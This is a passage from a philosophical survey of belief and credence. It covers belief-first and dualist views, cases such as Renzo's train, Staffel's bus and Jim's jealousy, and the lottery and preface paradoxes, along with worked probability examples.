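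Holton argues that if people reason with credences, they should find the first version easier than the frequency version, which is the opposite of what happens. The first version supplies the degrees of confidence that Bayes' rule needs, whereas anyone given frequencies would have to work these out first. If people instead do explicit arithmetic with what they believe, the frequency version should be easier, because 9 / (9 + 89) is a simpler calculation. He adds that someone might find a positive result more worrying in one version than in the other without realising that both describe the same situation. People often take different attitudes to equivalent claims that are worded differently, but it is hard to see how someone could have the same credence in two different ways.

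The argument is convincing about explicit calculation but less so about ordinary confidence, since reading "90%" on a page may not produce a credence of 0.9 that the mind can then use. Holton admits that he needs more support to extend the point to all explicit reasoning about probability. His argument also depends on why natural frequencies help. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016), most scholars agree that they help but disagree about why. *Games, Beliefs and Credences* concludes that Holton's attack on credence fails but reveals constraints that a theory of belief has to meet.

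Holton explains only some uncertainty as belief about chances. Someone who hears rumours about a trusted friend may stop confiding in him without thinking about probabilities. Holton says that this person has "partial beliefs", meaning that they take seriously both the possibility that the friend is honest and the possibility that he isn't. The person needn't assign numbers to these possibilities, or even rank one above the other. Moon and Jackson use Holton's evidence from reasoning problems to support their own view, but they would describe this person as believing that the friend might be dishonest.

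### What "probable" means

David Christensen asked what "probability" means in these beliefs. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated on Friday's test. If "probability" means her own confidence, then her credence is a belief about her credence, which is circular. The belief would also be about herself, when she was thinking about Jocko. If "probability" means frequency, she must believe something like "in cases of a certain type, four people in ten cheat". But she can suspect Jocko without having thought about any such group. Objective chance doesn't help either, since the test is over and the chance that he cheated is now 0 or 1.

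Moon and Jackson accept these objections and turn to epistemic probability, which is roughly how well a person's evidence supports a claim. Before multiplying, a person can truly say that 567 × 123 is unlikely to be 69,741, and afterwards that it very likely is. The frequency and the objective chance did not change, so she must have meant something else by "likely".

Moon and Jackson mention several ways to define what it is for a claim to be probable for someone, without choosing between them. It might be that her knowledge or evidence supports the claim well, or that an ideal thinker in her position would be fairly confident of it. A belief-first philosopher should be wary of the last definition, because it explains probability in terms of confidence, and the belief-first view was supposed to explain confidence in terms of probability. The definition needn't make ordinary thoughts about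 probability too sophisticated, though. As Moon and Jackson point out, a child can think that her mother is probably at home without having heard of ideal thinkers.

If probability depends on evidence, we also have to ask whose. Suppose that Ann is 0.75 confident of rain and Ben is 0.25 confident. If each belief is about the believer's own evidence, both can be true, yet Ann and Ben seem to disagree. Lennertz reports that Buchanan and Dogramaci, who also defend the belief-first view, respond by adopting relativism, on which the truth of a belief about probability depends on who is assessing it. Ann can then judge Ben's belief false. This preserves the disagreement, but readers who don't already like relativism may think that a theory of confidence isn't reason enough to accept it.

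### Children and animals

Keith Frankish objects to this view because we attribute degrees of confidence to children and animals that have no concept of probability. But the view requires less of children than he assumes, since a fairly young child can think that Sally is probably at the mall, might be at home and couldn't be at the North Pole, without understanding statistics. This reply works better for children who can say such things than for infants or mice.

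Moon and Jackson borrow an example about a dog from Seth Yalcin. A dog called Fido trots up to Yalcin, who tells a friend, "Fido thinks I might give him a bone." Few people would object to this remark. Yalcin used the example against theories on which "might" means something like "is compatible with what I know", because Fido surely has no beliefs about what anyone knows. Moon and Jackson reply that Fido could have a simple concept of *might* without the ideas that philosophers use to analyse it, just as people have a concept of knowledge without a correct definition of it.

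Simpler animals are a harder case for this view. Moon and Jackson cite research on mice and honeybees as evidence that they behave probabilistically. They imagine bees that find nectar at one place nine times in ten and at another five times in ten. The bees always check the better place first, and go to the other only if the first has no nectar. It is tempting to say that the bees are more confident of finding nectar at the first place, but much less tempting to say that they believe nectar is more *probable* there.

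Moon and Jackson think the bees may have neither attitude. When someone leans on a hot stove, their nervous system registers the heat and their hand jerks away before they believe anything about the stove. A mechanism inside the bee could similarly keep track of nectar without the bee itself being confident of anything. Moon and Jackson suggest that when a creature is sophisticated enough to have real confidence, we are equally willing to say it has simple concepts of likelihood.

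This answer is consistent, but it makes the view difficult to test. Whenever an animal seems to have credences but no concept of probability, a defender can either say that it has the concept or attribute its behaviour to a mechanism rather than credences. The second option would be harder to defend for bees that choose flexibly and combine what they learn about nectar with what they learn about predators than for bees with one fixed routine. Moon and Jackson do not say which real animals have credences, and they say that the question needs more research.

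### Confidence without a view of the evidence

People can also be unsure what their evidence supports. Jason Konek devised a case of this kind, and Lennertz supplies the details. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain enormous prime number, 2^82,589,933 − 1, ends in 1 or 3. Large primes can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and she hasn't worked out which digit it is, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. But she knows that the rules of arithmetic settle the matter. She therefore thinks that the probability on her evidence is either 0 or 1, and doesn't believe that it is 0.5. (The number in fact ends in 1. Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in turn, and dividing this exponent by 4 leaves a remainder of 1.)

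Moon and Jackson discuss a similar case and reply that a person's total evidence includes her knowledge that her other evidence is hard to interpret, which makes the claim about as likely to be true as false. This fits their notion of probability, on which a true statement about the product of two numbers can be improbable until someone does the multiplication. But the standard mathematical theory gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. If the everyday notion doesn't, it may not obey the usual axioms, and the belief-first view then loses its short explanation of coherence. This makes it hard to keep both the reply to Amy's case and the argument from coherence.

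Lennertz proposes that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 0.5 without believing it. Accepting a claim in this sense means relying on it for some purpose, such as deciding whether to ask a neighbour to look for the package. In another of his examples, Zelda keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she works out a tip for her table of five. Her parking is about to run out, so she tells everyone to add $10. She has accepted that the tip is $50, though she knows that figure is wrong.

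Lennertz thinks a defender could say either that Amy's acceptance is itself a credence or that it only makes her act as if she had one. On the first option, some credences aren't beliefs, so the view becomes one about thoughts in general. We can also usually decide what to accept, whereas Amy can't decide to be more confident that her package has arrived. The second option avoids this by denying that she is 0.5 confident. But she might well call it fifty-fifty even if she had nothing to decide, and it is hard to see why she would be wrong about how confident she is.

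### Claims that are almost too hard to grasp

Jackson later argued against the view that she had helped to defend. In Jackson (2021), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, Sally tells her mother about a quarrel: Billy said that Erica said that she knows that he believes that she is angry with him. Her mother can only just follow this. She knows that Sally tends to take Billy's side, so she is moderately confident that it is true. The argument runs:

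1. There is some claim p that a person can grasp although she cannot grasp anything more complex.
2. She can have a credence in p.
3. "Probably p" is more complex than p.
4. Nobody can believe a claim that they cannot grasp.

So she can have a credence in p without being able to believe that p is probable. The argument applies to any view that treats a credence in p as a belief whose content adds something to p, such as "probably" or "it is 0.7 likely that".

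One objection is that comprehension may fade gradually instead of stopping at a definite point. Jackson replies that a single possible person with a definite limit is enough, though she admits that Sally's mother may not be a perfect example. Someone might also suggest that "probably" only gives p a certain shading, so anyone who can grasp p can grasp it with the shading. Jackson answers that the shading would then be part of the person's attitude and not of the claim, which is her own view.

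Disbelief poses a harder problem. Most philosophers think that to disbelieve p is to believe not-p, which is also longer than p. By the same reasoning, Sally's mother could believe Sally's report but could not disbelieve it. Jackson prefers to treat disbelief as a separate attitude, which she acknowledges is unorthodox. She also suggests that "not" adds less complexity than "probably", partly because two "nots" cancel out. But the mother has to add only one "not", and it isn't clear why it would be easier to grasp just because a second would cancel it.

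A belief-first philosopher could also reply that the mother, having just followed the report, can think "that's probably true", using "that" to refer to the whole report. She wouldn't have to fit the report inside a longer sentence, much as we can call a long proof correct without reciting it. Jackson could object that this is a belief about a claim, while the mother's credence is about Billy and Erica. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest against views that require the believer to hold p and its probability in mind as one long thought.

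### Other ways to put belief first

Easwaran's view avoids this problem because it adds nothing to what people believe. On his account, credences summarise the overall pattern of a person's beliefs, together with the threshold set by how she weighs being right against being wrong. Suppose a woman has lost her keys and her threshold is 0.8. She believes they are in the kitchen or the hall and not in the car, but withholds judgment about which room. We can represent her as giving 0.5 to the kitchen, 0.4 to the hall and 0.1 to the car, because "kitchen or hall" then gets 0.9, which is above her threshold, while each room alone falls below it.

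The numbers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would fit those beliefs equally well. Her other beliefs might decide between the two sets. If she is about to toss a fair coin, she could consider the claim that either the keys are in the kitchen or the coin will land heads. With 0.6 for the kitchen, the claim's probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is just enough for belief. With 0.5 it is only 0.75. If she believes the claim, the set with 0.6 is the better summary. But most people have no opinion about such odd combinations, so their beliefs will often fit a wide range of numbers. Critics will say that she can still feel surer of the kitchen than of the hall. Dominik Kauss, who also avoids adding to the content, identifies a person's credence in a claim with her tendency to believe it.

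Moss instead gives a different account of the contents of belief. Moon and Jackson assume that people believe propositions, which are true or false, and that "it will probably rain" expresses one. Some philosophers of language say that the sentence expresses the speaker's confidence in rain without describing anything. If they are right, believing that it will probably rain isn't believing a proposition, and the reduction of credence to belief fails as Moon and Jackson state it. Moss agrees that no proposition is involved but still counts the attitude as a belief. She takes the contents of belief to be sets of probability spaces, which are assignments of probabilities to possibilities. The content of the belief that it will probably rain is roughly the set of all assignments that make rain more likely than not.

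On Moss's view, credences are beliefs, and the probability is part of what is believed, but not as an extra claim about evidence. Moss therefore doesn't need to say which kind of probability people have in mind, and Amy needn't have any opinion about what her evidence supports. But Moss has to give up the idea that propositions are the basic objects of belief. Jackson is unsure whether the case of Sally's mother counts against Moss's view, because that depends on what a person has to grasp to believe a set of probability spaces.

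## The view that belief and credence are separate attitudes

Dualists hold that neither belief nor credence reduces to the other. On their view, a woman who believes that the sun will rise and that she will go to the gym, but is surer of the sunrise, has two beliefs and two separate credences. A credence-first philosopher would count only the two credences. Because dualists posit more attitudes than their opponents, they have to explain what each kind does that the other couldn't.

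Dualists can argue that we need credence by reusing objections to the belief-first view, such as the case of a claim so complex that someone can grasp it but not the same claim with "probably" added. It is harder for them to show that we need belief, because they have to answer Kaplan's Bayesian challenge, according to which belief is unnecessary if it agrees with credence and harmful if it doesn't.

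### Taking things for granted

Ross and Schroeder's *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2011) describes a man called Renzo who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The Canal Street Express costs $3 and will get him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop at Canal Street, in which case he will also owe a $5 fine. His expected cost is $3 on the express and 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $7 = $4.50 on the Broadway train, so he takes the express.

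Renzo has ignored a great deal. The fare may have gone up, the Broadway train may be too late even if it stops, and someone may mug him on the way. He isn't certain that none of this will happen, but if he tried to allow for everything that might, the shop would close before he had finished. Ross and Schroeder say that he treats some uncertain claims as true. In outline:

A person treats p as true in her practical reasoning if she compares her options the same way she would when supposing that p.

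People can't always stop to think about which claims to treat as true. That thinking would itself require them either to ignore some possibilities or to consider all of them, which is impossible. So they must treat some claims as true automatically. Doing this in all circumstances would be dangerous, because they would then risk their lives on things they are only fairly sure of. Ross and Schroeder therefore expect people to have default dispositions to treat claims as true, which give way when the harm a mistake could do is salient. They propose that having such a disposition towards a claim is at least part of believing it.

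Ross and Schroeder argue that even a very high credence in something doesn't guarantee a disposition to take it for granted. They imagine a more careful Renzo, who allows for a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. His expected costs are now $3.0003 and $4.5002, so he still takes the express. He acts just as he would if he took it for granted that his ticket would work, and his credence is high enough to make this rational, but he never takes it for granted. If he reasoned like this every time, he would have the credence without the disposition.

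They also imagine a man called Quirin, who treats claims as true when his credence is between 0.99 and 0.999999 but treats anything he is surer of as merely very probable. If belief were credence above some level, he would believe the claims he is surest of, although he has no disposition to treat them as true. This is a problem only if believing a claim requires a disposition to treat it as true. A credence-first philosopher could say that high credence usually produces this disposition and that Quirin is an exception, much as someone might be in pain without wincing.

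### How much belief simplifies

Suppose a woman is choosing where to hold a party, and the choice depends on ten independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain and whether the caterer will turn up. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and to be thorough she would have to consider how each venue would do in every one. If she treats eight of the answers as settled, only 2² = 4 combinations are left.

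The drawback of this saving is that small risks add up when a person ignores several of them at once. If her credence in each of the eight answers is 0.99, the probability that all eight are correct is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, so she has ignored a chance of nearly 8% that at least one is wrong. With credences of 0.999, that chance would be about 0.8%.

Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, discusses this role for belief and finds a difficulty with it. She gives an example in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), an exchange of essays with Clarke. You want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match, but you can't remember where it will take place. Your credence is 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and your credences in rain at the three venues are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Your overall credence in rain should then be

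> 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772

If you take it for granted that the match isn't in Los Angeles, you can no longer use this figure, because it still includes the weather there. You should rescale your credences in the other two venues to 0.5 each, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. Staffel calls this adjustment pseudo-conditionalization. It works like conditioning on evidence, except that you haven't learned anything and can go back to your old credences afterwards.

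The adjustment is easy with three cities. But to stay coherent, a person would also have to adjust all her other affected credences, and people only approximate conditioning even when they do learn something. If relying on a belief required all this calculation, it would no longer simplify reasoning. Staffel thinks limited reasoners may have to accept some incoherence to keep their reasoning manageable. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* instead proposes a less demanding form of the adjustment, which depends on beliefs about which claims affect the probability of which others.

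Belief may not be the only attitude that simplifies reasoning. According to *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, acceptance and imagination can do it too, although credences can't. Alexander Dinges has argued instead that credences simplify reasoning and beliefs don't. Acceptance does seem to help, since Zelda saved herself some arithmetic by settling on a $50 tip that she knew was slightly wrong, without believing anything false. A dualist can reply that Zelda chose her shortcut, whereas Renzo didn't choose to ignore muggers. If people had to choose every shortcut, they would face the regress that Ross and Schroeder describe.

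### Blame, inquiry and taking a stand

Dualists have proposed other roles for belief. Lara Buchak argues that praise and blame depend on belief, not on high credence. A man who is 0.6 confident that his sister broke a vase shouldn't blame her 60% as much as he would if he had seen her do it. He should find out whether she did it, and until then he shouldn't blame her at all. Buchak thinks even a very high credence may not be enough, as when someone relies on a crime statistic to judge which of two people probably stole a phone. A credence-first philosopher can answer that blame requires a particular kind of evidence, or a higher threshold than belief does.

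Jane Friedman distinguishes the two attitudes by their roles in inquiry. A detective who is 0.95 confident that the butler did it can sensibly go on investigating, because high credence leaves the question open. If she *believes* that he did it, she has closed the question, and it would be odd for her to go on wondering who did. But people do double-check things they believe, for example by going back to see whether they locked the front door. Friedman's supporters could say that someone who does this has reopened the question and for the moment doesn't believe the answer, but this implies that people lose and regain beliefs rather easily.

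Jackson combines several of these ideas, adding that beliefs let a person take a stand and have a view of the world. In *Settling the Unsettled*, she again argues that belief might have several roles. But these roles support dualism only if a single state fills them all, and it isn't obvious that one does. Someone might treat it as true that her flatmate finished the milk when she writes a shopping list, but not when she considers blaming the flatmate. Dualists could say that she believes it and that blame requires something more, but then blame is no longer a reason to posit belief.

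### Being wrong about something

Ross and Schroeder argue that high credence can't be belief because a false belief is always a mistake. If a woman believes that a shop is open and it is closed, she is wrong. If she merely has a credence of 0.9 that it is open, she can say that she took no stand and gave some probability to its being closed. Fantl and McGrath had already used this argument against fixed credence thresholds for belief. Ross and Schroeder point out that it also applies to thresholds that depend on the stakes, including the one they find in Fantl and McGrath's own work.

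They argue that an attitude can't make someone wrong about a claim if it allows that the claim might be false. A credence below 1 allows this, so it can't be what makes someone wrong. On their account, a person who believes that a shop is open is disposed to reason as if it were. If the shop is closed, she is wrong because her reasoning starts from a situation that isn't the actual one.

The argument doesn't affect the view that belief is credence 1. Someone with a credence of 1 that the shop is open gives no probability to its being closed, so she is wrong if it is closed. Defenders of a lower threshold can use Dorst's comparison with exam grades to argue that we judge one state by two standards. A credence of 0.9 in a falsehood might be reasonable as a credence but still count as a mistake because it is above the threshold for belief.

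Everyday speech gives Ross and Schroeder some further support. Suppose a man says, "I think Steve will win, but I'm not sure." If Steve loses, his friends can still tell him he was wrong, and he can't fairly reply that he had only called it likely. So people can be wrong about something while admitting that they might be. Ross and Schroeder could say that the man has two attitudes, one that makes him wrong and another that makes him unsure. The example is consistent with that explanation but doesn't require it.

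### When the stakes change

Ross and Schroeder use an argument from stability against views on which the threshold for belief moves with the stakes. They hold that a fully rational person doesn't gain or lose a belief just because her preferences or other credences change in a way that gives her no evidence for or against it. On those views, she would do so all the time.

Suppose Sarah is choosing a sandwich for lunch. A friend has told her that the one on the right of the fridge is almond butter, and her credence in this is 0.95. If the friend was mistaken, it is peanut butter. There is also a tuna sandwich, which she can recognise. She prefers almond butter to tuna as much as she prefers tuna to peanut butter, so the sandwich on the right is clearly the better choice. Then her taste for almond butter slowly fades. When her preference for it over tuna falls below 1/19 of her preference for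 tuna over peanut butter, she should switch to the tuna. If believing requires a credence high enough to act on, she also stops believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, although only her tastes have changed.

This looks even stranger for nearly certain claims. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. If the threshold for belief rises with the stakes, then when someone offers her that bet, the threshold exceeds her credence, and she no longer believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.

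Dualists can say that people in these situations keep their beliefs but stop relying on them. Staffel believes that a bus at 9:30 will get her to the office for meetings at 10. Suppose her credence in this is 0.97, taking an earlier bus would mean a loss of 1 unit in wasted time, and being late for an ordinary meeting would mean a loss of 5. The expected loss from waiting for the 9:30 is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, which is less than 1, so she does well to take the bus for granted. On a day when being late would mean a loss of 500, the expected loss is 15, and she should catch the earlier bus. Ross and Schroeder would say that she still believes the 9:30 will be on time, but that attending to the consequences of a mistake overrides her usual disposition to rely on that belief. The next morning she can return to her normal routine without checking the timetable again. Dropping the belief and forming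 it again a day later would waste effort.

Dualists disagree about the details. Staffel leaves open whether the person keeps the belief on the important day or gives it up and forms it again. Jackson thinks a person in this position can still rationally hold the belief but ought to rely on her credence. Jackson uses this to explain away the impression that higher stakes can make a belief irrational or take away knowledge. Ross and Schroeder assume for the sake of argument that higher stakes can take away knowledge, and show that their account can explain how. On their account, someone who is actively believing a claim is disposed to treat it as true there and then, and can't be justified in actively believing it when treating it as true would be irrational.

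The argument from stability doesn't work against a fixed threshold. Stella's credence is above 0.9 before and after the offer, so her belief doesn't change. A threshold that depends on stakes could be tied to the situations a person usually faces instead of the one she is in. Ross and Schroeder reply that such a threshold no longer explains why someone seems to lose knowledge when the stakes rise, which was the main reason for letting it move. A credence-first philosopher who doesn't think that knowledge depends on stakes can accept this. Clarke can also say that the offer makes Stella take seriously a possibility she had been ignoring, so her credence falls below 1 and she temporarily stops believing.

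Moving thresholds have the opposite problem with claims that make no difference to anyone. Ross and Schroeder's example is the claim that when Dalí painted *The Persistence of Memory*, his moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. Nobody's choices depend on this, so any credence in it is high enough to act on, and the simplest version of the view implies that we all believe it. Weatherson's version also requires a credence above 0.5. But suppose a man knows that a tossed penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads. Weatherson's version implies that he believes the next penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads, when surely he could withhold judgment.

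### Testing the answer to the Bayesian challenge

Staffel's bus example also shows how dualists can answer Kaplan's dilemma. On ordinary mornings, her belief and her credence favour the same bus, but the belief is still useful because relying on it takes less thought. On the important morning, the belief would mislead her, so she sets it aside.

But she has to notice which sort of morning it is. If she had to calculate with her credences every day to find out whether the belief was safe to use, the belief would save her no effort. Ross and Schroeder avoid this by making the override depend on whether the bad consequences of a mistake are salient. That requires no calculation, but it can fail. If being late would be a disaster and this doesn't occur to her, she will wait for the 9:30 as usual. Belief therefore does some harm, as the dilemma predicts, and dualists have to claim that people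 would be worse off without it, which seems likely. Ross and Schroeder accept that a thinker with unlimited capacity would have no need for belief.

Some defenders of this view compare belief with intention. Michael Bratman argued that people need to settle on plans in advance because they can't reconsider all their options at every moment, and many philosophers now accept that intentions aren't just combinations of beliefs and desires. Belief might similarly settle what is true, so that people don't have to reconsider every possibility. The comparison is helpful, but it shows only that people need to treat some questions as settled. Clarke would say that they do this by temporarily giving the answer a credence of 1, which doesn't require a second kind of attitude.

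### Clarke and Staffel on whether there are two states

Clarke argues that credence is a generalisation of belief, in the way that ellipses are a generalisation of circles. He imagines a country called Freedonia, which reforms its marriage law to recognise partnerships with different degrees of commitment, with traditional marriage as the highest degree. Clarke thinks that Ramsey and de Finetti did something similar for belief when they introduced a graded state defined by its connection with action. He agrees with Andrew Moon that a firmly held belief isn't *more* of a belief, just as a strong marriage isn't more of a marriage. But we can still introduce a graded concept that has belief as a special case.

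The history shows what Ramsey and de Finetti were trying to describe, but not how many kinds of state people have. Clarke also separates credence from the feeling of confidence, and allows that belief and confidence may be distinct. So philosophers who use "credence" for something close to everyday confidence could hold that belief and credence, in their sense, are separate attitudes without disagreeing with him.

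Staffel argues that the two attitudes have incompatible roles. Belief lets us treat a claim as true and credence lets us treat it as uncertain, and nobody can do both with the same claim in the same piece of reasoning. When her partner promises to bring home Indian food, she takes for granted that it's coming and doesn't cook, although she isn't certain, because the restaurant might be closed. So outright belief isn't certainty, and she concludes that it isn't a point on the scale of uncertainty either.

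Yet she accepts Clarke's slogan that belief is credence 1 in a context, as a claim about how to *model* belief. While she plans her evening, we can represent her as giving the takeaway a credence of 1. If someone asks her to bet on it, we should use a lower number. Clarke replies that a model with two concepts may describe a mind with one kind of state. He says he can't understand what degrees of belief are supposed to be if they aren't literally degrees of belief. He agrees that the maximum degree is special, because only someone who has it can sincerely assert a claim outright. He also doubts that all the psychological evidence Jonathan Weisberg has collected for dualism concerns degrees of belief, because some studies measured reported confidence or explicit judgments of probability.

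Staffel's argument from incompatible roles doesn't seem to show that belief and credence are separate attitudes. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 also have incompatible roles, and nobody thinks this makes them different kinds of attitude. A stronger argument for dualism would be that a person can believe a claim and have a credence below 1 in it at the same time, and can draw on either. While Staffel is asleep, she presumably still believes that the 9:30 bus is reliable and is still a little unsure of it. Clarke's view gives her a credence of 1 in some contexts and 0.97 in others, but it is less clear what the view implies about someone who isn't reasoning.

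### Whether belief and credence can come apart

Weak dualists hold that belief and high credence are separate attitudes that always occur together, so they need to explain the perfect correlation. Credence-first theorists explain it by saying that there is only one state. Strong dualists avoid the problem by pointing to actual cases in which one attitude occurs without the other.

Jackson's *On the Independence of Belief and Credence* has the largest collection of these cases. She asks what is psychologically possible and what is rational. In one case, a jealous man called Jim believes that his partner is cheating on him, although he admits that he has hardly any evidence and that it is unlikely. In another, a philosophy student who has just read Descartes and Hume becomes less than 0.5 confident that he has hands, but still believes that he does. Both combinations can be possible without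 being rational, though Jackson thinks the student's might be rational.

In another of her cases, which she takes from Martin Smith, a reliable witness says that a Blue Bus Company vehicle hit someone, and you believe it. Then you learn that the company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town. If the witness is right 85% of the time, your credence should be

> (0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.0425 / 0.185 ≈ 0.23

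Smith thinks you may go on believing the witness. Patrick Maher makes a similar point about science. Past theories have needed correction so often that we should give today's theories a low probability of being exactly right, yet it seems reasonable to accept the best ones. Maher uses the word "accept", but Jackson suggests that similar considerations may justify belief.

People can also have a high credence without believing. Before someone rolls a fair die, your credence that it won't land on six should be 5/6, but many would say you should withhold judgment. Friedman argues that you may withhold judgment at almost any credence. Suppose you have no evidence about ten unrelated claims, give each a credence of 0.5, and withhold judgment on all of them. Your credence that all ten are true should be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and your credence that at least one is true should be about 0.999. Friedman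 thinks you may withhold judgment on both, since you have no evidence about any of the ten.

Jackson argues that a credence-first philosopher can't explain these cases by moving the threshold for belief. If the threshold rises with the stakes, it should be high for Jim, because his partner's fidelity matters enormously to him. Yet he believes his partner has been unfaithful even though his credence in that is very low. It doesn't help to say that people believe whatever they find most likely, because Jim thinks his partner has probably been faithful. The philosopher might reply that Jim has two credences in the same claim, one high and one low, which guide him on different occasions. Jackson finds this odd, and points out that it wouldn't help explain people who have a high credence and deliberately withhold judgment.

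The case of Jim is less decisive than Jackson suggests. Jim may fear that his partner is cheating, or keep imagining it, without believing it. A belief-first philosopher can also easily explain the case by saying that Jim believes his partner is cheating and also believes that this is unlikely. Jackson replies that people can have a credence without an explicit belief about probability. That is a fair general point, but Jim himself acknowledges that the probability is low.

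Jackson also argues that it is hard to accept some independence between belief and credence without accepting more. Many philosophers think that a rational person can withhold judgment on a claim at any credence between 0 and 1. If so, it isn't clear why rational belief should require a credence above 0.5. One answer is that belief is a commitment, while withholding judgment is not. Jackson replies that a high credence is a kind of commitment too, and we don't object when someone combines it with withholding judgment.

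She thinks this independence is useful in disagreements. Someone whose equally thoughtful friend rejects her political convictions could lower her credence in them and still believe them. This would respect the friend's judgment without requiring her to abandon her convictions whenever an intelligent person disagreed. A critic might object that it lets her admit her convictions are probably wrong and keep believing them anyway.

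Jackson leaves open how such people would behave, and asks what distinguishes someone who believes a claim with a credence of 0.7 from someone who withholds judgment with the same credence. Ross and Schroeder's account suggests that the believer would normally take the claim for granted when making plans, while the other person would allow for the possibility that it is false. But this makes it hard to see how belief with a very low credence could be rational. Ignoring a small chance of error is justified because it simplifies our reasoning, whereas in the bus case the chance of error is 0.77. A dualist who thinks that you may still believe the witness needs a different reason, perhaps that testimony supports belief in a way that statistics don't.

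## Lottery tickets, prefaces and statistical evidence

If the Lockean thesis is true, we can work out whether a person ought to believe something from how confident she ought to be of it. Jackson separates the thesis into two parts, because a philosopher can accept one without the other. According to the sufficiency part, a person ought to believe something if her rational credence in it is high. According to the necessity part, she ought to believe it only if that credence is high. Each part has well-known counterexamples, though most of them rely on further assumptions about rational belief.

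### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and a credence counts as high if it is at least 0.95. The paradox needs four premises:

1. Coherence: a rational person's credences obey the probability axioms, and here they match the odds. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, as it is for every other ticket, and her credence that some ticket will win is 1.
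2. Sufficiency: she ought to believe whatever has a rational credence of at least 0.95. So she ought to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100. She also ought to believe that some ticket will win.
3. Closure: if she ought to believe each of two things, she ought to believe their conjunction. Applying this repeatedly, she ought to believe that all 100 tickets will lose and that one of them will win.
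4. Consistency: she ought not to believe a contradiction.

The first three premises together contradict the fourth. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the lottery can have more tickets. For a threshold of t, any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the same contradiction, so 21 tickets are enough at 0.95 and 1,001 at 0.999.

Someone who accepts both parts of the Lockean thesis comes into conflict with closure at the sixth ticket, long before the hundredth. Her credence that the first five tickets will all lose is 0.95, which just meets the threshold for belief. Her credence that the first six will all lose is 0.94, so the necessity part forbids her to believe it, even though closure requires her to.

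The paradox also arises without a lottery. In a later paper, Smith considers 100 flips of fair coins. The probability that a given sequence of heads and tails won't come up is 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is higher than any threshold below 1 that a philosopher is likely to propose. The sufficiency part therefore implies that a person ought to believe of each possible sequence that it won't come up, even though one of them must.

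Many philosophers respond that she shouldn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, however confident she is. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, finds this response intuitive. If a woman can rationally believe that her ticket will lose, it is hard to see why she bought it or doesn't throw it away. She can also sensibly think that she might win. The point about throwing the ticket away is weaker than it looks, since a man who believes that his house won't burn down may still keep his insurance. But people are reluctant to say flatly that their ticket will lose, and the sufficiency part doesn't explain why.

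### The preface paradox

David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. A historian has written a book containing 100 independent claims, each of which she has researched well enough to have a credence of 0.99 in it. It seems that she ought to believe every claim in her own book. By closure, she ought then to believe that they are all true. But her credence in this should be

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

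and the necessity part forbids her to believe something with a credence of 0.37. Authors often admit as much in their prefaces when they take responsibility for any remaining errors.

With 100 claims, her credence that the book contains an error is about 0.63, which is too low for belief at a threshold of 0.95. With 299 claims, her credence that they are all true falls just below 0.05, so by the sufficiency part she ought to believe that at least one is false. She then has 300 beliefs that can't all be true, and closure again leads to a contradiction.

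We can solve the lottery paradox by refusing to believe lottery claims, and we lose little by doing so. Solving the preface paradox the same way is much harder to accept, because the historian would have to stop believing what she wrote. Her claims are also independent of one another, so they could all be true, whereas the 100 claims that a ticket will lose can't all be true. Jackson therefore considers keeping the sufficiency part and dropping the necessity part in response to the preface. The historian could then believe that all of her claims are true while having a credence of only 0.37 that they are. But anyone who keeps the sufficiency part still needs a solution to the lottery paradox.

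### A stolen phone

Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* gives an example that doesn't use closure. You leave a seminar room to get a drink and return to find that someone has stolen your phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and you know neither of them well. Suppose your only other evidence is that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. If there are as many men as women, men commit 10 of every 11 such thefts, so your credence that Jake took the phone should be 10/11, or about 0.91.

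If you had to bet on one of them, with only money at stake, you should bet on Jake. But Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he took the phone. If you accused him, he could fairly protest that you had no evidence about him in particular.

She then changes the case. Men and women are now equally likely to steal, and a witness who is right 90% of the time tells you she saw Jake take the phone. Your credence in his guilt should be 0.9, slightly lower than before, yet it now seems reasonable to believe he did it. No threshold gives both results. If the threshold is 0.9 or lower, you ought to believe Jake is guilty in both cases. If it is between 0.9 and 0.91, you ought to believe it only in the statistical case, the reverse of what seems reasonable. If it is higher than 0.91, you shouldn't believe it in either case. Letting the threshold depend on the stakes doesn't help, because the stakes are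 the same in both cases.

In another of Buchak's examples, belief disappears as credence rises. Kelly is on a game show and thinks another contestant, who hates her, will choose the winner. Her credence that she won't win is 0.95, and she believes that she won't. Then she learns the producers will pick the winner with a fair 100-ticket lottery. Her credence that she won't win rises to 0.99, but Buchak thinks she should now believe only that she *almost certainly* won't.

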